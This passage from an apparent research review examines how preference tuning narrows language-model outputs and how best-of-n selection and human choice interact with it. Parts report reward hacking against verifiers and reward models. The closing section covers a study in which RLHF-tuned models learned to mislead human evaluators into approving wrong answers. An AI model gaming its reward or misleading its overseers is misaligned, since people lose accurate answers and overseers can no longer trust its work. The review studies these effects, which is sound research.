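With $\beta$ still at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.2, the favorite opening appears in 73% of drafts instead of 88%, and all four drafts share an opening 29% of the time. At $\alpha = 1$, the generator reproduces the raters' split, except that it is still biased toward the starting model.

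Slocum and colleagues don't recommend going that far, because quality dropped in their experiments when $\alpha$ was large. They suspect that some disagreement between raters is noise, and that exaggerating the majority view removes it. In the study's preference data, raters disagreed 37% of the time. The researchers report that moderate settings give more variety with less loss of quality than raising the temperature does.

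The formula describes training carried to its optimum, and DPO on Olmo 3 clearly stopped well short of that. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed so little variety from the Think line because supervised training had already made the outputs nearly alike. The preferred and rejected answers were then nearly alike too, which left DPO little difference to learn from. DPO can even add variety, as it did for Instruct on school math (21 points). That could happen if the preferred answers were ones that the supervised model rarely gave.

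### Early reports, and whether RLHF was to blame

People suspected that approval tuning made outputs more alike long before anyone measured the effect stage by stage. In 2022, users asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a tuned model from the GPT-3 family, for a random integer between 0 and 100, and found that it kept answering 97. In another story, OpenAI researchers had tuned a model to score well with a positive-sentiment classifier, and its text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. Users called this behavior mode collapse and blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

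The best-known example turned out not to involve reinforcement learning. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples. In 2023, critics of the RLHF explanation ran the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and it did not settle on 97. They found that the untuned model was not consistently less predictable than the tuned ones across several prompts, and concluded that supervised fine-tuning was the more likely cause.

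The Olmo 3 figures fit that conclusion fairly well. But the conclusion rules out only the algorithm as the cause, not selection for approval, because fine-tuning on highly rated samples also selects for approval, much like the rejection sampling that Lambert describes.

Others objected that the 2023 test measured how uncertain the model was about its next word, which they considered the wrong thing to measure. A model can have many ways to continue each sentence and still end up writing about a wedding every time. People who generated many poems found text-davinci-003 much more monotonous than its predecessor, and ChatGPT wrote almost nothing but cheerful rhymed quatrains. When researchers collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT in 2023, over 90% were the same 25 jokes. The critics granted that this kind of sameness was hard to measure. They had tried embeddings and given up, because texts they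 saw as similar had embeddings that were far apart.

Developers may also want a model's outputs to narrow. If a model is 80% sure of a fact, it should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in four answers out of five. Four identical answers to a factual question are fine, but four identical condolence messages leave the user nothing to choose from.

### The Artificial Hivemind and its reanalysis

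Asking several models may not do much to help a user escape one model's habits, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 responses from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, at a temperature of 1.0. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

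The paper's best-known figure shows 1,250 responses from 25 models asked for a metaphor about time. The responses fall into a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgments, 25 per item. Reward models matched human ratings less well on responses that divided people. So the signal used in tuning is probably least accurate in the cases where a choice between different drafts would matter most.

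In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed both the finding of two groups and the baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and 11 other topics. In their data, a two-dimensional plot like the original preserves only 25–41% of the variation between embeddings. Clustering methods that used many more dimensions found between 4 and 52 groups per topic, depending on the method. Time was also one of the least varied topics, which made it a favorable example for the original claim.

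Schaeffer and colleagues then had a language model, Claude Fable 5, note what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses and a weaver in 13.6%. In responses from 43 of the original study's models, the shares were 90.2% for rivers and 3.3% for weaving. They describe this as one dominant idea with a long tail of rare ones.

That refutes the description, but someone choosing among drafts would still often find the same idea in all of them. Four responses drawn at random from the newer pool would all mention a river 42% of the time, compared with 66% for the older pool. If responses were split evenly between two ideas, all four would match only 12.5% of the time.

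The objection about the baseline is more serious. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarities with those of responses to unrelated requests, which have a cosine of about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than that, whether models or people wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median cosine for these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of the original experiments, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the excess is real but far smaller than the first comparison implied.

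The new baseline isn't neutral either, because it consists of model responses. If all the models share a style, that style raises the baseline and hides part of the effect. Human responses would settle this, but Schaeffer and colleagues dropped the submissions they collected because they suspected that most came from language models.

The two papers disagree less than the dispute suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the original as claiming "just two primary clusters", but another version of *Artificial Hivemind* refers only to two prominent regions in the picture and says that the unrelated pairs are not a matched baseline. The objection applies less to the Olmo 3 study because it compares models on the same prompts, with Base as the reference. But that study relies just as heavily on embedding distance, which nobody has checked against human judgments of similarity at a comparable scale.

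### Can a prompt bring the variety back?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, after training. The only such change they tested was switching off the reasoning. Whether others work depends on the kind of change.

Raising the temperature is the crudest way to get more varied responses. It gives unlikely words a better chance at every step, so it adds small errors throughout and seldom leads to a different message. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-tuned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor. At normal settings, the doctor is Dr. Amelia in both of the stories they print. At a temperature of 1.4, one of two stories starts with Dr. Amelia again and then turns into fragments of code. Jiang and colleagues went up to 2.0 with a sampling rule called min-p, which discards words much less likely than the most likely one,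 and 81% of response pairs still had a cosine similarity above 0.7. The effect may depend on the request, since Meta reported in 2023 that tuning made its Llama 2 models insensitive to temperature on factual prompts but not on creative ones.

Rewording the request does more, at least on some measures. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, such as asking for an unexpected domain or telling the model that it is a poet who avoids clichés. All five made the embeddings spread out in more directions, and the poet prompt raised one count of these directions from 43.7 to 120.2 for the pooled responses. The ideas changed less. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labeling model could classify, but that model failed to classify twice as many as before. The effective number of ideas rose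 from 3.3 to 4.0, which is not statistically significant. In NoveltyBench, a benchmark they cite, a general instruction to be novel also helped only marginally.

These prompts still produce each response separately, so the model can't deliberately make one differ from the others. When asked for several different answers at once, it can, because it sees its earlier answers while writing the next one. The prompt for diverse values that Zhang and colleagues tested worked this way, and they call the method negatively correlated sampling.

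The metaphor data contain an accidental test of the same idea. Of the 750 responses about time, 132 offered several metaphors without being asked. The models compared time to 37 different things, 26 of which appeared only in those 132 responses. The effective number of comparisons, calculated from the share of each, was 6.2 for all responses and 1.9 for those that gave only one metaphor. Five of the 15 models wrote most of the responses with several metaphors, so some of the gap may come from differences between models. But the gap suggests that the models can still produce rare ideas, and that drawing one response at a time seldom brings them out.

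This also partly reconciles the two camps. Training can make a model's default outputs alike without removing its ability to write different ones, and the measurements of collapse all cover default outputs. A product that shows four drafts could prompt its model for four different ones, with no extra work for the user.

Changes to training would make that step unnecessary for the developer, but there is less evidence for them. Karouzos and colleagues advise drawing supervised data from more than two teacher models. Yet their two lines ended with almost the same low variety, and they suspect that broader data slow the decline without changing where it ends. They expect that the training objective will need a change of the kind Slocum and colleagues propose.

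It is unclear how much quality drops when outputs are more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues did not check whether their reworded prompts produced better or worse metaphors, and a fourth draft that differs from the others only because it is bad does not give the user a useful extra option.

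## Experiments that apply both selections with a machine as selector

Similarity measures don't show whether the variety left in a tuned generator's outputs is worth choosing from. Testing this requires one judge to choose an output and another to evaluate the choice. People are slow and expensive in both roles, so most experiments use a reward model to choose.

A complete experiment has four arms: the generator before and after preference tuning, each with and without best-of-$n$. The second selection's gain is the improvement of best-of-$n$ over a single draw, and comparing this gain before and after tuning shows how much tuning has reduced it. Few studies run all four arms. A study of only the tuned generator can show that selection still helps, but not how much more it would have helped before tuning.

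The selector can't be used to judge quality, because the score of the output it picks rises with $n$ whether or not the outputs get better. Meta saw a mild form of this problem in 2023, when it compared its Llama 2 chat models with ChatGPT. The Llama 2 models won by more when Meta's own reward model was the judge than when GPT-4 was, although they won over 60% of the time with GPT-4 too. Some researchers pay human raters instead, and others use only math and coding problems, where a program can check the answer. For open-ended requests, the least expensive judge is a gold reward model.

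Testing many values of $n$ takes only one pool of outputs per request. Rank the $N$ outputs in the pool by the selector's score. The output in place $i$ from the bottom wins a draw of $n$ when the other $n-1$ all rank below it, which has probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

The average quality of the pick is the sum of the outputs' gold scores, each weighted by this probability. When $n$ reaches the size of the pool, the estimate uses only one output's gold score per request, so such a curve is noisiest at the largest $n$.

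### WebGPT, 2021

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment with all four arms. They trained models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with up to 175 billion parameters, to answer questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web and citing what they found. The models first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. The researchers then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers and used it in two ways, separately and together. They tuned the generator against it with reinforcement learning, and they drew up to 64 answers per question and kept the one it scored highest. Contractors judged the resulting answers.

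The contractors preferred best-of-64 answers from the imitation-trained model to its single answers 68% of the time. They preferred single answers from the reinforcement-learning model to single answers from the imitation-trained model 58% of the time. Combining best-of-64 with reinforcement learning gave little improvement over best-of-64 alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggested two reasons. Both methods optimize the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize, and reinforcement learning lowers the generator's entropy, so 64 draws vary less. They didn't test the two separately. To test the first, a researcher could select among the tuned model's answers with a reward model trained on different comparisons. To test the second, a researcher could raise the tuned model's temperature until its answers were as varied as before tuning.

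Simple arithmetic may explain much of the result without either reason. On the Bradley-Terry scale, best-of-64's 68% win rate corresponds to log odds of 0.75, and reinforcement learning's 58% to 0.32. If approval is normally distributed and log odds grow in proportion to the average gain in approval, reinforcement learning achieved about as much as best-of-4 would have. Adding best-of-64 to that amounts to best-of-256, which should beat plain best-of-64 only about 54% of the time. Around 650 comparisons would be needed for 54% to be two standard errors above a tie. Two selections that worked well on the same criterion would therefore also have seemed to add little to each other, so the WebGPT result is weak evidence for either suggested fault.

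Some of the 68% probably had nothing to do with taste, because each of the 64 attempts browsed the web afresh and the reward model could compare their findings afterward. Nakano and colleagues also note that the reward model had learned mostly from outputs of imitation-trained and best-of-$n$ models, which may have made it harder for best-of-$n$ to exploit than for reinforcement learning.

Human raters can catch a reward model's learning errors, but these contractors were poorly placed to catch errors that people share. The researchers found that labelers struggled to spot subtle fabrications. They also warned that the procedure rewards models for citing sources labelers find convincing, even if those sources don't reflect the evidence fairly.

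Some other experiments replaced the contractors with a second reward model trained on separate comparisons. It predicted human preference well as long as the generator had not been tuned with reinforcement learning, so a machine judge may be least reliable in the arm where both selections apply.

### Temperature after tuning

Meta's work on Llama 2 somewhat supports the entropy explanation. The developers drew up to 100 answers per request at different temperatures and recorded the highest reward model score. After preference tuning, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 answers rose to between 1.2 and 1.3, and Meta concluded that developers must readjust the temperature as tuning proceeds. This makes sense if tuning concentrates a generator on fewer outputs and extra randomness restores some variety.

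The highest score, however, was the selector's own, so the finding concerns approval and not quality. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) could check quality because it used competition math problems. The answers came from Gemma 2B, a small Google model, without further tuning. When a perfect checker picked among them, the best temperature rose with the number of answers. When a learned verifier picked, lower temperatures generally gave more correct picks, and at high temperatures accuracy fell faster as the number of answers grew. Higher temperatures make answers more random, which adds bad answers as well as unusual good ones, and the verifier sometimes mistook a bad one for the best. The effect of more randomness therefore depends on how well the selector recognizes quality.

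In early rounds of selection, Meta fine-tuned each version of the model on the best-scoring answers from the version before. As a side effect, the third version got worse at some things, such as rhyming lines in poems. Meta then mixed in the top answers from all earlier versions and reported that this fixed the problem, though it published no figures. The added answers resemble the reference data that theorists recommend for retraining loops.

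### Where selection on an imperfect score peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far a single selection can go before it backfires. Their generator had 1.2 billion parameters and only supervised fine-tuning. The selecting reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and learned from 90,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, the gold score under best-of-$n$ closely follows

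$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The researchers settled on this form using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it on up to 60,000 draws, so its success there was a real prediction. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and reaches $a^2/4b$. As the selecting reward model gets larger, $b$ falls smoothly, so the peak comes later and higher.

The formula can give a rough idea of a second selection if training perfectly reproduces best-of-$m$ and the same reward model then picks among four. Suppose the peak lies at 4 nats, or about 150 draws. The gold scores, as percentages of the peak, would be:

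| Training | Before the pick | After a pick among 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 63.9 | +63.9 |
| Best-of-4 | 63.9 | 89.6 | +25.7 |
| Best-of-16 | 89.6 | 98.8 | +9.2 |
| Best-of-64 | 98.8 | 99.6 | +0.8 |
| Best-of-256 | 99.6 | 95.3 | −4.3 |

The pick becomes nearly worthless well before it becomes harmful, and the harm is small at first.

Normally distributed errors can't produce the fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute it to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. The researchers had seen tuned models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

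The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes too far in calling this rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. Quality can also improve throughout under Khalaf and colleagues' theorem on turning points, and at very low temperatures the verifier that Chow and colleagues used did better with more answers.

Since the generator started without preference tuning, the experiment covers one selection and can only suggest what happens with two. The researchers also tried a generator with 6 billion parameters, which started from a higher gold score. It gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the selector's score and the gold score was about the same. This may not hold for a generator improved by tuning, because tuning may already have exploited the selector's weak spots.

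The other hint concerns fresh feedback. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is $d(a - b \log d)$, with its own constants. Suppose a developer splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

so two rounds score $0.69\,b\,d$ more than one round of the same total length. Gao and colleagues left the test of these assumptions to future work. A person's live pick resembles a round with a fresh signal only in so far as her errors differ from those of the reward model used in training.

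### Selecting from a generator that is already tuned

Four years later, Aouad and colleagues used the same design with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a generator that its developer, Alibaba, had already tuned. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 requests from a public chatbot comparison site. About a third of the requests were about coding. They paired the responses to make up to 300,000 comparisons, which a gold model with 70 billion parameters labeled. They then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels. The test used 128 other requests, with 8,192 responses to each.

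Selection still raised the gold score, by an amount that depended on how much comparison data the selector had learned from. For each selector, the researchers took the highest gold score over all values of $n$ up to 8,192 (about 8 nats). This peak gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, as their theoretical bound predicts. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, though the gain may not grow by the same percentage because the fitted line has an intercept.

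The pattern held when the labels were noisy. The Bradley-Terry rule produced labels that differed from the gold model's ranking 33.6% of the time, and the fit was only slightly looser. The pattern also held when the researchers used exponential tilting instead of best-of-$n$, though they only reweighted the existing responses and didn't train a second generator.

Unlike the reward model in WebGPT, these selectors were trained on comparisons between the tuned generator's own responses, so they could detect differences that the earlier tuning had left. This gives the second selection an advantage, and a product that ranked its drafts with the reward model from its training would probably gain less.

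Aouad and colleagues also examined the distribution of gold scores for four of the test requests, and all four had a longer tail on the low side. The strongest skew, −0.75, was for a request for motivational story topics. In such a distribution, the worst responses lie far below the average and the best only a little above it, as they would if quality had a ceiling. A standard correction for that skew reduces the gain from always picking the best of four responses by about a tenth, from 1.03 standard deviations to roughly 0.94, and reduces the gain from much larger sets by more.

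The experiment has no untuned arm, so it doesn't show whether tuning caused the skew or how much more selection would have gained from Qwen3 before Alibaba tuned it. It does count against the view that tuning leaves nothing to select.

A developer can use logged data to estimate how large $n$ should be in best-of-$n$ selection for a particular generator. Schweisthal and colleagues reuse one pool of samples to estimate how well best-of-$n$ performs at many values of $n$, and they allow for errors in the model that predicts the reward. Their cautious rule chooses the $n$ with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draw. This guards against doing worse than no selection, as measured by the logged rewards.

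### Training the generator for the selection that follows

Nakano and colleagues had proposed improving on the disappointing combination by adapting the tuning objective to the selection that follows. Balashankar and colleagues did this for approval with their transformed rewards, which raised best-of-4 win rates by a few percent. The model that judged those gains agreed with human labels about 77% of the time, roughly as often as human raters agree with each other, so the gains might be smaller or larger with people. The transformations designed for two and four options also beat the rival methods with 32, so a developer may not need to know exactly how many drafts a user will see.

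Chow and colleagues did the same for correct answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model gets credit for every correct answer. In their version, credit depends on whether the answer that wins the selection is correct. When a program can check answers, a simplified form trains only on correct ones and weights each request by

$$\frac{n\,p^{\,n-1}(1-p)}{1-p^n}$$

where $p$ is the model's failure rate on that request. With $n = 32$, a problem that the model solves half the time gets practically no weight, because 32 tries will almost certainly include a correct answer. A problem it solves 5% of the time gets a weight of 0.40, and one it solves 1% of the time gets 0.85. The training effort goes to requests where the whole set tends to fail.

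Before this training, Gemma 2B solved about 22% of the math problems with a single answer. A learned verifier choosing among 32 answers raised this by about 5 points, to 26.8%, while a perfect checker would have raised it by 38 points, to 60.0%. After training with the verifier in the loop, a single answer was right about 26% of the time and the verifier's pick 30.8% of the time. The verifier's choice still added about 5 points, so this kind of tuning improved single answers without removing the gain from choosing among several.

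Training the model for use with a perfect checker raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers to a math problem was correct from 60.0% to 67.0%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the chance that at least one of 16 programs worked rose from 61.6% to 67.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which tunes for single answers, lowered the HumanEval figure to 59.8% and slightly lowered the math figure, so a perfect chooser had a worse set to pick from than with no tuning. This is the best support so far for the entropy explanation of the WebGPT result, although the loss was under two points.

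The reward-model explanation also gets some support. Ordinary tuning against the verifier, followed by selection with the same verifier, performed poorly, and the researchers suspect reward hacking. The method that worked best when the verifier picked the answer also used that verifier in training, but it rewarded a pick only if the answer was correct, so the generator learned not to offer wrong answers that would fool the verifier. Using the same selector twice seems safe if something independent of it judges the outcome during training. An answer key can do this for a math problem, but for a condolence message only the recipient's reaction would serve, and developers don't normally have it.

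Later methods differ mainly in how they divide credit among the answers in a set. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) gives an answer credit in proportion to the chance that every competing sample is strictly worse. A rival method tested in *The Best of N Worlds* rewards only the best answer, by its margin over the second best. Under either rule, a second draft as good as the first adds almost no credit, which would steer a generator away from offering four equally good versions of one message.

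### What a machine selector leaves out

In all these experiments, neither the selector nor a machine judge knows anything the generator doesn't. Researchers could give both of them a fact about a message's recipient that the generator never sees, and measure how much the gain from selection increases. Without a step like that, the results are weak evidence about personal requests, where a live choice should help most.

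A reward model also scores every answer the same way, however many there are. A typical WebGPT answer runs to about 130 words, so a person would need more than half an hour to read 64 of them and could not realistically read 8,192. The gains at large $n$ therefore apply to automatic filtering before the user sees anything. Even with two to four options, results from a reward model may overstate the gains from a person's choice, because a person skims and may give the last draft less attention than the first.

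Finally, best-of-$n$ always picks an output, even when all of them are bad. For 40% of the math problems in the first Gemma test, none of the 32 answers was correct, and the verifier picked one anyway. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) calls such a pick the "least-bad" candidate and trains a reward model on choices that include an outside option, so that it learns which outputs are good enough as well as which are better. A user can refuse four hollow condolence messages, but an ordinary best-of-$n$ experiment would still pick one and count its score toward the gain from selection.

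## Studies of people judging and choosing tuned outputs

Most studies in which people, not reward models, judge tuned outputs cover only part of the problem. Some let people choose among several outputs but don't check whether they chose a good one. Others check the answers but have people judge them one at a time.

### How often people choose the default answer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied such choices among 15,000 people recruited by the polling company YouGov, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each country, the sample matched the population on age, gender, education and region. The researchers put together 60 everyday requests, such as "How do I improve my public speaking skills and overcome stage fright?" For each of 20 requests, each person read four short answers and picked the one they preferred.

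All four answers came from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model that Meta had already tuned on human preferences. One was the model's default answer. For the other three, the researchers prompted the model for different perspectives on a pair of opposing values, then picked by hand one answer favoring each value and one balanced answer.

For 70% of the requests, the values came from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who found that values around the world vary mainly along two dimensions. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (personal autonomy and tolerance).

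People choosing at random among the four answers would pick the default 25% of the time. In the survey, the default's share ranged from 35% in India to 61% in the United States. Having a choice therefore changed which answer people got 39% of the time in the United States and 65% of the time in India.

Whether the change helped them depends on why they passed over the default. Suppose the Luce rule holds because each option has a shared score plus a personal part that varies from one individual to the next. A standard result then gives the average gain from having all four answers instead of only the default, where $P$ is the default's share:

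$$\log \sum_j e^{r_j} - r_{\text{default}} = -\log P$$

If the random part is instead only carelessness, and the other three answers are as good as one another, then the default is the best answer for everyone and choosing any other answer is a mistake.

| Country | Default's share of picks | Gain from choosing, if departures reflect taste | Loss from choosing, if departures are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
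| United States | 61% | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Italy | 53% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| France | 51% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Brazil | 45% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| India | 35% | 1.05 | 0.31 |

Gains and losses are in points on the Luce scale, on which the condolence drafts scored between 0 and 1. The same picks are consistent with either a sizeable gain or a sizeable loss, so counting picks can't show which occurred. A researcher would need to know whether the same person repeatedly departs from the default in the same direction.

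The default's success also suggests that people weren't choosing mainly by values. The default answer usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, so people with those values had two suitable answers and would have split their votes between them. Perhaps the default read better because the model wrote it without having to take a position. Participants also hadn't written the requests themselves, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people might judge answers to their own requests differently.

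### What the 41% figure measures

The study's best-known result is that the 21 models' answers in English align with only 41% of human preferences. The researchers scored each person's choices as 1 for a secular-rational or self-expressive answer, 0.5 for the balanced answer and 0 for the opposite pole, then averaged the scores on each dimension. GPT-4o scored the models' replies the same way by comparing them with the balanced answer. Nearly all the models scored as secular-rational and self-expressive. The 41% is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both dimensions.

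This calculation leaves out every pick of the default answer, because including that answer would have given one pole an extra option. It therefore omits people who always preferred the default, even though the models serve them best. The 41% describes people's leanings only when they rejected the default.

The published figure also rests on few picks per person. An American who saw 20 requests saw about 14 that concerned the Inglehart-Welzel lines. With 61% of picks removed, five or six remain, or about three per line. If everyone chose at random among the three remaining answers, a person's average over three picks would reach 0.5 or more on a given line with probability 17/27, and on both lines about 40% of the time. If the lowest model scores were near 0.5, random clicking would produce almost exactly the published figure. The match may be a coincidence, and people certainly weren't all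 clicking at random. But the wide spread of scores is weak evidence of diverse tastes until someone shows that a person's picks on some requests predict her picks on others.

Including the default picks gives more data on each person and shifts scores toward self-expression. But a substantial group in every country still leans toward survival values, and people remain evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational values. So there is probably real disagreement, mostly within countries, though its size is uncertain. The five national distributions looked much alike, perhaps because requests for travel tips and wedding toasts don't raise the issues that divide nations.

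The evidence about what the models leave out doesn't depend on the survey. Zhang and colleagues report that in 60–80% of cases, a model's four replies to a request included no traditional or survival-oriented one. Their average for traditional values is slightly above that range, with 85% of sets missing them, while 70% were missing survival values. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help. The lean away from such replies was weaker when requests were in French, Italian or Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival-oriented replies.

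### Asking for four different answers at once

As a remedy, the researchers use negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of reply in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by prompting for four replies that represent diverse values.

When asked "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o gave four ordinary replies that all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the person's mind. When prompted for diverse values, it offered in one reply to talk through the task, in another suggested starting with just five minutes of work, and in a third defended slowing down as valuable in itself.

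The share of sets with a survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%, a smaller gain than the rise from 15% to 60% for traditional values. The prompt did not name either kind of value.

The researchers then tested whether a developer could learn more from picks among the more varied replies. They took requests from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from many backgrounds talked with language models and rated the replies. They built sets of four replies in three ways: ordinary sampling from one model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and negatively correlated sampling from one model. GPT-4o made the picks, always favoring one of the four values, and the researchers tuned two Llama models on them. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the larger model, tuned with DPO, better than its original version at expressing the chosen value.

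| Value favored in the picks | Ordinary sampling, 1 model | Ordinary sampling, 21 models | Negatively correlated, 1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

A tuned model that had learned nothing would win about half the time. With ordinary sampling, the judge always wanted traditional replies, but the model learned almost nothing about that preference from the judge's picks. The information formula predicts this result when the options don't differ on the point in question. When no reply stood out, the researchers chose the winner arbitrarily, as a user might among identical drafts.

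Even values that the models already express by default were easier to learn from varied sets of replies. Pooling 21 models helped only a little, because their replies leaned the same way. The new sampling improved results in 31 of 32 combinations, although Zhang and colleagues say that it improved every method they tried. The exception was the smaller model prompted with examples of survival values, which did better with the 21-model replies.

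Stronger optimization didn't make up for uninformative sets. When the researchers used reinforcement learning with the ordinary sets to favor traditional or survival values, models tended to collapse into refusals, and at weak KL penalties some answered "no" to almost everything.

Using the same judge to pick and to evaluate is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the option sets. But GPT-4o applies one fixed preference to every request, while people's preferences are less consistent and mixed with judgments of style and accuracy. The experiment therefore gives an upper estimate of what a developer could learn from the same number of human picks.

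The human version is the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons during 2025. In each turn of a conversation, they chose among four replies from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. In the first turn, one reply was the default and the other three came from negatively correlated sampling, which produced all four replies in later turns. In PRISM, by contrast, all replies in later turns came from the model whose reply the person had preferred in the first turn, so that first choice limited the later ones.

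The researchers told annotators to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might want. They also included tests in which only one reply was relevant to the request, and removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed these or other checks. Still, the annotators aren't typical users. They all had to know some English, and people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call.

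The dataset could help answer the question the survey left open. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the typical annotator completed 26 conversations. When ten people disagree about the same four replies, their other choices can show whether the disagreement reflects stable tastes. Earlier datasets rarely allowed this kind of analysis. Anthropic's widely used collection has about 169,000 comparisons, but most came from 28 people.

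### Annotators who saw less and less difference

Annotation records that Meta published for Llama 2 in 2023 show how people's choices changed as the model was tuned. The models are long out of date, but the design is unusual. Annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons for safety and helpfulness combined, collected in 14 weekly batches. Each annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses, picked the better one, and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (a category that also covered "unsure"). Meta retrained the model as the batches came in and used the latest versions to generate new responses.

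Over time, the share of "negligibly better" and "unsure" ratings rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Meta attributed this to better models giving annotators two equally good responses, which made it hard to choose. One would expect this if training removes the differences that people could later use to choose between responses.

But other things also changed between the first batch and the last. Meta asked annotators to begin with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, so two responses may have been about equal in quality because both were bad, not because both were good. The average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens and the average conversation from 547 to 1,008, so annotators had nearly twice as much to read before comparing responses. Meta also kept adding annotators, and the last batch was 45 times the size of the first. The record combines helpfulness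 and safety comparisons, and a change in their proportions could also have changed the ratings.

The rating scale is also ambiguous because it puts "negligibly better" and "unsure" in the same category. An annotator comparing two near-copies, who has nothing to choose between, gives the same rating as one torn between two very different responses. Meta would have had to show old and new model versions to the same annotators on the same prompts to separate the explanations.

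Meta's reward model was also less accurate in close cases. On helpfulness comparisons, it predicted the annotator's pick 80.7% of the time when the annotator rated the winner "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for the lowest category, which is close to chance. Either annotators were guessing in the closest cases, or they had reasons that the reward model couldn't detect. A live pick would add something that training missed only if they had such reasons.

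With Llama 3, in 2024, Meta changed the procedure in ways that would counter this trend. Each pair of responses came from two different models, whose training data and methods could differ. Llama 2's pairs had already come from different variants, at different temperatures, but the newer models could differ more in their strengths. Meta also made the prompts harder as the models improved, so that the models could still make mistakes.

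The third change let annotators edit the preferred response after choosing it, or tell the model how to improve it. The edited version ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one. Editing lets annotators contribute even when both responses are equally good, provided they can see what the responses lack. These changes came with many others, so we can't tell from Llama 3's quality what effect each one had.

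### After tuning, people approved more wrong answers

An annotator who says "negligibly better" at least knows that she can't tell the responses apart. Tuning that makes people confidently wrong would be worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this on tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, a model wrote a solution to an algorithmic problem, and the researchers checked it against an average of 34 tests. The models were small (7 billion parameters), and the researchers compared each before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

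The study used three reward signals. The first was a reward model trained on people's untimed judgments of similar arguments. The second was a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checked each program with about 2.4 simple tests, so the third signal rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

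The human evaluators were 35 experienced English readers hired online and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgments, and none knew whether an answer came from the tuned or the untuned model.

| Task and reward signal | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted | Rise in overall approval |
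|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judged arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

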